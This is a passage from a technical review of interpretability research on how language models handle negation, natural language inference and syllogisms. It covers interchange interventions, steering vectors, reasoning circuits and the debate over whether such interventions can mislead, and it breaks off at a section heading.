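*r* = Σ *mᵢρᵢ*

The answer is T if *r* is +1, F if it is −1 and U if it is 0. For the assumption "Jack did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "Jack visited PlaceA", *m* is 1 and the relative polarity *ρ* is −1, so the answer is F. If the claim is "Jack visited PlaceB", *m* is 0 and the answer is U regardless of the polarities. The formula assumes that at most one assumption matches the claim.

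The researchers first tested whether seven open-weight models answered as the algorithm would.

| Model | Accuracy with a matching event | With a non-matching event | With one matching event among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
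| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Only the first three models passed the threshold of 85% on every test. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered T to almost everything. Limited computing resources restricted the search for subspaces to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen's preference between T and F 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant assumption. For Phi, the ratio was 15.

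### Ruling out rival variables

Doan and colleagues learned a separate subspace of 64 directions for each variable, at every second layer. In most swaps, several variables could explain a correct result. If the source differs from the base only in the claim's polarity, for example, then its relative polarity and its answer differ too, and copying any of the three would reverse the base's answer. The researchers therefore used sets of swaps for which the rival variables predict different answers. The main ones are:

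| Variable to copy | How the source differs from the base | Correct answer after the swap | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | Both polarities flipped | Reversed | Copying relative polarity or the source's answer, which are both the same as the base's |
| Claim's polarity | Only the assumption's polarity flipped | Unchanged | Copying the assumption's polarity, relative polarity or the source's answer |
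| Relative polarity | One polarity flipped | Reversed | Copying only the polarity that stayed the same |
| Relative polarity | Both polarities flipped | Unchanged | Copying either polarity on its own |
| Matching | The source matches and the base does not, and relative polarity is opposite | The answer that the base's own polarities give | Copying the source's answer |

The swaps for the assumption's polarity mirror those for the claim's polarity. The table gives the lowest IIA across each variable's controls, for the best layer at two tokens.

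| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, after "Answer:" | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, after "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Assumption's polarity | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Matching | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| Relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Qwen appears to do this computation in stages. The two separate polarities work best as variables at layers 14 and 16, matching works best at layer 16, and relative polarity works best at layer 18. By the token after "Answer:", the separate polarities mostly no longer work as variables, but relative polarity still does. The scores for the separate polarities are rough, since changing the number of directions moved them by up to 22.6 points, compared with at most 2.2 points for relative polarity.

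The models also depend on these subspaces. At the end of the claim, replacing the contents of one with those from a random prompt lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size.

The algorithm also predicts the effect of changing two variables together. Doan and colleagues began with a base whose event did not match, so the answer was U. They copied the matching variable from one source and relative polarity from a second, whose event also did not match and whose answer was therefore U. The base's answer should then switch to F or T, depending on the second source. It did so in 92.3% (F) and 98.5% (T) of cases in Qwen, and in 62.8% (F) and 92.3% (T) in Phi. Swapping only one variable succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases.

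### Where relative polarity fails

A variable in the algorithm has the same meaning whichever input it comes from. To test whether the same holds in the model, Doan and colleagues copied relative polarity from source inputs into base inputs. All the bases had matching events, while some sources had matching events and others did not.

| Source's event | Source's relative polarity | Correct effect | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, after "Answer:" | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, after "Answer:" |
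|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Same as base | Answer stays | 98.4% | 98.3% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Matches | Opposite | Answer reverses | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Does not match | Same as base | Answer stays | 11.0% | 0.1% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
| Does not match | Opposite | Answer reverses | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With a non-matching source, the model hardly ever kept its answer when it should have. The near-perfect last row is therefore not a success either, because the answer changed whichever value the source had. The swap did not copy relative polarity from these prompts.

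Doan and colleagues suggest that the models may form relative polarity only for matching events, or may represent or interpret it differently when no events match. In that case, the answer is U whatever the relative polarity is, so the model does not need it.

The way they trained the subspace could also be responsible. A fifth of the training swaps paired a non-matching source with a matching base. In all of these, the source had the opposite relative polarity, so the correct answer was the reverse of the base's. Training therefore rewarded any subspace that reversed the answer when swapped in from a non-matching source, whether or not it carried the source's value. The researchers acknowledge that a subspace with a more consistent meaning may exist. Training on both values would be the obvious way to look for it.

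The same problem may affect the joint swaps, which also took relative polarity from a non-matching source. Copying only the matching variable should make the model answer according to the base's own polarities, and it usually does. But in the joint test, copying only that variable almost never gave the target answer, so the target must nearly always have been the opposite of what the base's polarities implied. A swap that reversed the answer regardless of its source would therefore have passed the test. Joint swaps in which the source and base have the same relative polarity would settle whether this happened. Without them, the 63–99% success rates are weaker evidence for the formula than they appear.

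A second difficulty arises even when the events match, because relative polarity is then +1 exactly when the answer is T and −1 exactly when it is F. Doan and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish their subspace from one that stores an abstract true/false decision. A subspace that stored only the model's verdict would also score close to 100% IIA, so the variable with the highest IIA is also the one whose identity is least certain. The subspaces for matching and the separate polarities score lower, but the controls give better reason to think that they hold those variables.

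A task that used relative polarity as an intermediate step could separate it from the model's decision. For instance, the model could classify whether two assumption-claim pairs have the same relative polarity. The relative polarity of one pair would then not determine the answer by itself.

### Other wordings and natural sentences

Doan and colleagues learned the subspaces from sentences with "did not" and tested them, without further training, on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Copying relative polarity from a "did not" sentence into a sentence with one of the other wordings worked in at least 98.3% of cases when the events matched. Results for the separate polarities depended more on wording. With "failed to", IIA for the claim's polarity was 66.9% in Qwen and 59.9% in Phi.

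So the subspace for relative polarity does not just detect the word "not". But it could encode either relative polarity or the true/false decision, since neither should depend on how a sentence expresses negation.

To test natural sentences, the researchers took 155 sets of four examples from MultiNLI. Each set combines the affirmative and negative versions of a premise with those of a hypothesis. Qwen labelled 80.2% of these examples correctly and Phi 54.8%. Swapping relative polarity at the token after "Answer:" shifted the preference between T and F in the right direction, or kept it there, in 84–95% of cases. Requiring the exact answer, with U as a third option, lowered the success rate to 60–83%.

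At the end of the claim, swaps that should have reversed the preference did so in only 41.4% of cases in Qwen and 62.0% in Phi. Transfer to natural text therefore works best at the token where the model is about to answer, as we would expect if the subspace mostly holds a decision. Matching transferred partly. Copying it after "Answer:" switched the answer between U and either T or F in 64–89% of cases, compared with at most 14% for relative polarity copied from the same sources.

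Even if the models follow the formula, it covers only a small part of NLI. It treats two events as matching only if their subjects, verbs and objects are identical, so it can't account for the relation between "dog" and "animal". It also wrongly gives U for "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" because the subjects differ, but the first sentence makes the second false.

### How models complete a negated phrase

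Working out what a negated phrase refers to is a different problem from comparing the polarity of two sentences. Zhou and colleagues studied this by having a model complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model could suppress words related to amphibians, or construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal".

The results suggest that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both construct the meaning of the negated phrase and suppress the original concept, but mainly construct. Early layers move information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then passes the result to the end of the prompt. Translating the output of these attention layers into words showed that "not gas" promoted "solid" and "not in Asia" promoted "America". The output promoted words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of the examples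 and suppressed words related to the original concept in over 30%.

The gap between those figures may exaggerate the difference. A language model labeled which words were related, and one related word among the top ten at any of several layers counted as a detection. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia", so construction was easier to detect.

The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested chose the right completion for only 45–58% of the negated prompts. But adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in over 95% of cases.

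Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a less rule-like process for factual questions. When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", models often answered "Madrid". Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their earlier answer in this way in 37–71% of the cases where they had correctly answered the same question without "not".

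Yoon and colleagues used DAS to find one subspace for the category of the answer, such as cities, and another for the preference among candidates in that category. Negation left the values in the category subspace largely unchanged and shifted those in the preference subspace in a similar direction even when the original answers differed. The shift favoured the answer the model most often gave to negated questions in that category. When that was the answer to be excluded, the model was especially likely to repeat it. An operation that used the original answer to decide what to exclude would not have this weakness.

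## Syllogisms: separating logical form from believable content

A model that applies a rule should apply it equally well to believable, unbelievable and meaningless content. Doan and colleagues could not test this with sentences such as "Jack visited PlaceA", because common knowledge makes them neither likely nor unlikely. Researchers can test it with syllogisms, whose validity depends only on their form, by keeping the form and changing the words until the conclusion contradicts common knowledge.

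### Four sentence forms

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it relates three categories. Each sentence takes one of four forms:

- All A are B.
- No A are B.
- Some A are B.
- Some A are not B.

In a syllogism, one category, the middle term, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, count 64 possible pairs of premises. If every category has at least one member, 27 of these pairs support a valid conclusion.

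The table shows one valid and one invalid form, each with a believable and an unbelievable conclusion. The arguments about the desert and about roses come from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026).

| Form | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C | Dolphins have fins; everything with fins lives in water; so dolphins live in water | Dolphins have fins; everything with fins lives in the desert; so dolphins live in the desert |
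| Invalid: all A are B, all C are B, so all A are C | Roses need water; flowers need water; so roses are flowers | Dogs need water; flowers need water; so dogs are flowers |

The argument about dogs shows why the second form is invalid, since both its premises are true and its conclusion is false. The argument about roses has the same fault, but the fault is easier to miss.

Some tests add a nonsense version, such as "all wugs are daxes, all daxes are feps, so all wugs are feps". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts its items into these three kinds of content. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also measures how consistently a model answers when only the content changes. A model that applied the rule would give the same answer whatever the content.

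### The content effect

People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject arguments with unbelievable ones, whatever their logical form. Researchers call this the content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports it in both people and language models. Content only modestly influenced judgments of simple NLI items, but the believability of the conclusion biased judgments of syllogisms.

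To measure the effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues compare accuracy, *a*, on four groups of syllogisms:

CE = ½[*a*(valid, believable) − *a*(valid, unbelievable) + *a*(invalid, unbelievable) − *a*(invalid, believable)]

A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were believable would score 1. A score of 0 means that believability makes no overall difference. A model that called every argument valid would also score 0, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy.

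The study tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 pairs of premises and used ten sets of words, one of which was "labradors, dogs and canines". The table gives results for two of the models, which either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
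|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 97.7% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

When answering directly, both models rejected about 39% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. All ten models showed a content effect in this setting, ranging from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B.

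### How a steering vector works

To find out where this bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues used steering vectors. They saved the hidden state at the last token before the answer, then averaged the states that led a model to answer "valid" and those that led it to answer "invalid". The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = *μ*(valid) − *μ*(invalid)

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 2) for "valid" and (1, 1) for "invalid". Then *v* is (2, 1). If the state for a new argument is (1.2, 0.9), adding *v* gives (3.2, 1.9), which is close to the "valid" average. Subtracting *v* from a state moves it towards "invalid".

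The researchers wanted a direction for the model's own judgment, so they grouped the states by the model's answers instead of the correct ones. They measured a vector's steering power by pushing each state away from the model's original answer and calculating the fraction of answers that changed. A steering power of 1 means every answer changed.

Steering is a cruder intervention than swapping, because it adds the same vector to every state and may produce states that no real sentence would.

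### Validity and plausibility overlap

In a second task, the models judged whether single statements were true in the real world. The difference between the average states for "true" and "false" gave a plausibility vector. The vector for each task could flip nearly all the answers in that task when applied in late layers, but neither vector had much effect in early layers.

The two vectors also pointed in similar directions. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, their average cosine similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

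For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed vectors for two other tasks: judging whether a request was harmful and judging whether one word was more general than another. These vectors had a similarity to the validity vector of at most 0.17 in absolute value. The word-generality task used the same words as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the overlap.

Each vector also worked on the other task. Adding the plausibility vector could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had a cross-task steering power above 0.75. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the highest value was only about 0.5.

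This is causal evidence that the two judgments share a direction, but it does not show what the direction represents. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, and the researchers took the hidden states just before the model gave its verdict. The shared part could be a general "yes" instead of a confusion between logic and fact. The comparison tasks only partly address this, because "more general" is not a favourable verdict. A better control would ask whether each argument contains a mistake, so that "yes" means invalid. If the overlap came from a general "yes", the similarity should then become negative.

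The overlap is somewhat correlated with the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). But the overlap can't be the whole cause, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect and left the similarity between the vectors about the same.

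Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models learn the association from their training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

### What reduced the bias

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in all ten models and lowered the content effect in every model except Qwen3-32B, where the effect was already small and stayed at about 0.06.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. Without reasoning, models did worse when the prompt reversed a real order, such as the ranking of US states by population. Their accuracy recovered with reasoning, and they used more reasoning for items further apart in the order.

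Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without any written reasoning. They subtracted the model's average hidden state for the single statements from its average for the syllogisms, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden states. They meant this to shift the model from judging facts to judging arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%.

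Because the reported accuracy is the average of the four groups, we can infer that accuracy fell from 99% to about 86% on arguments where logic and belief agreed, and rose from 64% to about 79% where they conflicted. The model made almost as many errors as before, but they were spread more evenly between the two kinds of argument.

The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, with accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70% and the content effect falling to 0.043. However, the paper's main results also give 96.70% as this model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, while the appendix gives 98.47% for that same setting. One of these figures may be a copying error.

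### Steering towards correct answers

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, computed a different vector by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. In eight small models, they added multiples of this vector, from −3 to 3, to the last token's state about three-quarters of the way through each model. The results below are for models that answered without examples in the prompt.

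| Model | Accuracy | Content effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no improvement | 17.5, no improvement |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.3%, no improvement | 7.1, no improvement |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

These content effects are not comparable with the earlier ones because Valentino and colleagues average two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called every argument valid would score 50 points even though content had no influence on its answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a general preference for one answer. They found that a negative multiple of the vector usually improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive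 multiple usually improved it on invalid arguments, as we would expect if the vector mainly moved the model between its two answers.

For the two models that did not improve, their method, K-CAST, chose the sign of the multiple separately for each argument. It finds the stored hidden states from training that are nearest to the argument's hidden state, checks whether most of them came from valid arguments, and pushes the model towards the corresponding answer. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0 points. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy stayed the same, and its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

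But the nearest-neighbour step classifies the argument as valid or invalid before any steering. The gain in Llama shows that its hidden states contain more information about validity than its answers do (claim 2), but not that the model can use this information unaided. Because the training and test arguments share the same syllogistic forms, the classifier could also succeed by recognising a stored form.

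The vectors transferred unevenly to other tasks, which suggests that they don't capture logical form in general. On ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether models detect when formal logic and sensible inference diverge, none of the three improved.

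Adding four worked examples to the prompt increased the content effect in six of the eight models, so worked examples were not a good substitute for steering.

### A circuit that suppresses the middle term

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied the computation that leads to the verdict, which steering does not examine. They traced individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, and called a set of heads a circuit if it was both necessary and sufficient for the model's performance.

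Their main model was GPT-2 Medium, and their main prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with various letters in place of A, B and C. They measured how strongly the model preferred C to B as the next token. In a second version of the prompt, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which removes the link between the premises. Copying the output of one head at a time from the first version into the second showed which heads depended on that link. The circuit works in four stages:

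1. Early heads respond to the repeated phrase "all A are" and promote B, which followed it the first time.
2. Other heads detect that B, the middle term, occurs twice.
3. Head 10 in layer 11 carries this information to the position of C in the second premise and lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, and the model's preference moves from B to C.

Translating the output of the layer 11 head into letters showed that the head lowered the score of whichever letter it attended to. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters and with "each … is" in place of "all … are".

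Suppressing a repeated term gives the right answer here without checking validity. In the invalid form "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", B also occurs twice, so the same strategy would wrongly produce C. The test could not detect this mistake because it used valid syllogisms and compared only the scores of B and C. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and say it does not use abstract logical rules.

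They then tried the circuit on all 15 forms that are valid without further assumptions. GPT-2 Medium scored above 60% on four of them, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. One of the four is "All B are C, some B are A, so some A are C". The circuit was sufficient for only one other form, on which the model scored 43%. These five forms are the only ones without "no" or "not". On the ten forms with negation, accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%, and the circuit was never sufficient.

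Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B showed similar patterns of suppression. Two small Qwen2.5 models suppressed the middle term at the last token instead. A similar pattern did not guarantee success, since Pythia 1B completed only 30% of the letter syllogisms correctly, while Llama 3.2 1B completed all of them.

World knowledge interfered when the researchers used real words. For arguments with true premises, such as "all men are humans, all humans are mortal", the letter circuit remained necessary and sufficient. For arguments with false premises, such as "all pilots are people, all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary, but keeping only its heads did not restore full performance, so other heads must have contributed.

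The first category gives a more direct sign of interference. Replacing A with another term should not affect the choice between B and C. When the terms were letters, the replacement left the model's average preference unchanged, but when they were words, it weakened the preference by 0.66 in raw score. So GPT-2 Medium uses the same heads for letters and words, which partly supports claim 4, but what those heads contribute depends on the content.

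### Choosing and applying a rule

A syllogism has only two premises for the model to combine, but propositional problems can include rules that are irrelevant to the question. With these problems, researchers can study how the model chooses a rule separately from how it applies the rule.

*A Implies B* (2024) uses problems with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". Given that A is true, B is false and D is true, the model has to give the value of C with a short proof. To begin the proof correctly, it has to choose the first rule and then find the fact that triggers it. Gemma 2 9B solved about 83% of these problems.

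The researchers found four groups of heads in this model. The first locates the rule that ends in C, and the second moves that information to the position where the answer will begin. The third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth selects A as the first word of the proof. Swapping the order of the rules in the prompt gave further evidence for the first group's role, because its heads depended most on the rules' positions.

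The four groups contain 13 heads. When the researchers gave every other head the output it would have had for a question about E, these 13 still produced 94% of the model's normal preference for the correct answer. Leaving out any one group reduced this to 17% or less. The model therefore uses different heads to choose the rule and to process the facts. Small transformers trained only on this task were nearly perfect, but they mixed the steps together, so good performance doesn't require separate components.

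*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies longer proofs that models write out step by step. In a preliminary test, four models were least certain when choosing which known fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. They were usually confident when writing the conclusion of a rule they had already chosen, so the study concentrates on the choices.

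For each choice, about 3% of the heads were enough to restore most of the correct behaviour in a corrupted prompt. The heads that processed the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and this processing was spread more widely. Switching off the most important heads for all three choices, again about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps to nearly zero on the researchers' own problems. The models could still write in the required format, but the steps no longer followed from one another. Switching off random heads did far less damage.

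Some of this damage may be a side effect, since Nguyen and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, which never happens in normal use. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, though by less. Both studies identified their heads on problems made of letters, so we don't know whether these heads would choose a rule as reliably if its conclusion were unbelievable, such as that dolphins live in the desert.

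### Can a model separate form from content?

Maraia and colleagues tried to make models' hidden states for syllogisms in ordinary words more like their states for syllogisms in letters. For several middle layers, they trained a small network to predict the hidden state for an abstract argument of the form "all A are B" from the state for an argument about flowers or dolphins. They then blended the prediction into the model's own states. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. The average score across six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100 in English. Networks trained only on English also raised it from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

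The transfer between languages suggests that the method does more than detect English phrases. But the steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate on worded English syllogisms than the unsteered models were on the letter versions. If the networks had only removed content, accuracy on the letter versions should have been a rough upper limit. The networks had learned to move towards abstract arguments of the same validity and away from those of the opposite validity, so they may have computed part of the answer themselves. This is a milder form of the problem with models trained on the pattern's label.

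A conventional program can separate form from content completely if it applies the logical rule and a language model handles the wording. Two systems in a 2026 competition on this problem took this approach. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used text patterns and a language model to extract each syllogism's form, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and got a perfect score on the first subtask. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that Qwen3 4B had a high content effect by itself but was useful for translating syllogisms into formulas for a theorem prover.

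When the models studied here answer directly, they don't fully separate form from content. Their hidden states carry information about form, and some of the same heads process both letters and words, but believability still affects the answer. Written reasoning usually gives form more influence without outside help, though the effect varies by model. In Maraia and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 50.8 to 81.7 but Mistral 7B's only from 30.2 to 34.3. K-CAST and the trained networks separate form from content more strongly, but they rely on components that learned from validity labels, so their results are weaker evidence that the models themselves had a content-free rule.

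## How a successful intervention can mislead

Unlike K-CAST, swapping hidden states adds no outside classifier, but a swap that changes the answer as the algorithm predicts still doesn't prove that the model stores the variable in the swapped part. The swap may have activated a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use, or the search for a subspace may have been flexible enough to match the algorithm to any network.

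### Switching on a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first unit is disconnected, so changing it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

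Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the swap copies | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| *h*₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (0.71, 0.71, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The disconnected unit differs between the inputs, so intervening along this direction also changes the dormant unit, which affects the output. DAS searches for directions that produce the right answer, so it could select this one even though *h*₂ never varies on ordinary inputs.

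Transformers have many disconnected directions. The feed-forward step in GPT-2 Small expands each hidden state from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses the result to 768 again, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked there for a variable that GPT-2 uses to complete simple sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". To answer "Mary", GPT-2 uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Copying that information from the same sentence with the names in the opposite order should make it answer "John".

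They used DAS to learn one direction inside the feed-forward step of layer 8 and another in the hidden state after that layer. In the table, a 100% reduction means the average preference for the correct name has disappeared, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Swaps that produced the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers in the feed-forward step | −8% | 0.0% |
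| The learned direction among them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the feed-forward step did not push GPT-2 towards the other name, yet replacing one direction removed almost half of its preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine representation of name position. They argue that swaps in the hidden state are less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for the NLI experiments because those mostly swapped hidden states.

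### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". Real inputs make a network's activity vary in many directions, including some that later steps ignore. A correct direction can therefore have a disconnected part too, and a test that penalises disconnected parts will reject good explanations.

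Their example is *h*₃ in the copying network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. So *h*₃, the one direction everybody agrees is genuine, loses 80% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1. Rescaling restores the full output of 5, although they expected it to make the loss larger. It also restores the full output for the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer. The test can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling, so the reply is right that it fails here. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the axes makes the illusory direction take the place of *h*₃. They think the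 distinction is meaningful in GPT-2 because the rotation there would have to mix numbers from separate components.

The two sides also disagree about how much was found in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues think an interchange accuracy of 4% means nothing was found, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference, because several components often contribute to an answer, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves, but the model still gives the same answer.

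Makelov and colleagues report the same effect for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where they learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned this way only has to make the model return the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

The reply weakens the examples more than the warning. Nobody would present an IIA of 4% as evidence for a rule, and Doan and colleagues got over 99% for relative polarity. But a high score does not show whether the network uses the same route on ordinary inputs. One easy check is to compare swapping the learned direction with swapping the whole component. The direction is suspect if it has a large effect when the whole component has none. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later co-authored the conference version of the original paper.

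### Hidden states that no input produces

Swapping parts of hidden states between real inputs can create a combination that no real input produces. Suppose all the normal states for some class lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some combinations of coordinates from normal states will fall outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

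They also measured the problem in practice for a version of DAS, for sparse autoencoders, and for adding the difference between two class averages. With all three methods, the altered states strayed from the distribution of states the model normally produces.

The steering vectors for "valid" and "invalid" work in the last of these ways, and Grant and colleagues give a small example of how it can go wrong. The normal states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A, as intended.

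But one unit in the next layer computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 0 for all four normal states and 0.5 for the altered one, and this unit alone causes the new answer. The network normally uses other units to recognise class A, so the successful intervention shows nothing about how it does so.

A value outside the normal range can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference or respond only to whether the value is positive or negative. But even a change that doesn't affect the final answer can still distort a claim about the layers in between. Harm can also go unnoticed because it appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a context in which the same altered state leads to a third answer that neither the context nor the normal states would have produced. Finding every such case would require testing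 all contexts, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and testing it in varied contexts.

Their remedy is to change how DAS learns its subspace. For each swap, they take real inputs that already have the values the swap should produce and average their hidden states. Training then minimises

DAS error + *ε* · distance from that average,

where *ε* sets the weight of the second term. For MoNLI, the target for a swap that should produce "more specific" in a sentence with "not" would be the average state over real sentences with both properties.

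In a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of *ε* brought the altered states closer to normal without lowering IIA. In artificial data with known variables, a version that used only the distance term cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept IIA above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden route may still be active even when the departure is smaller, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

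### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

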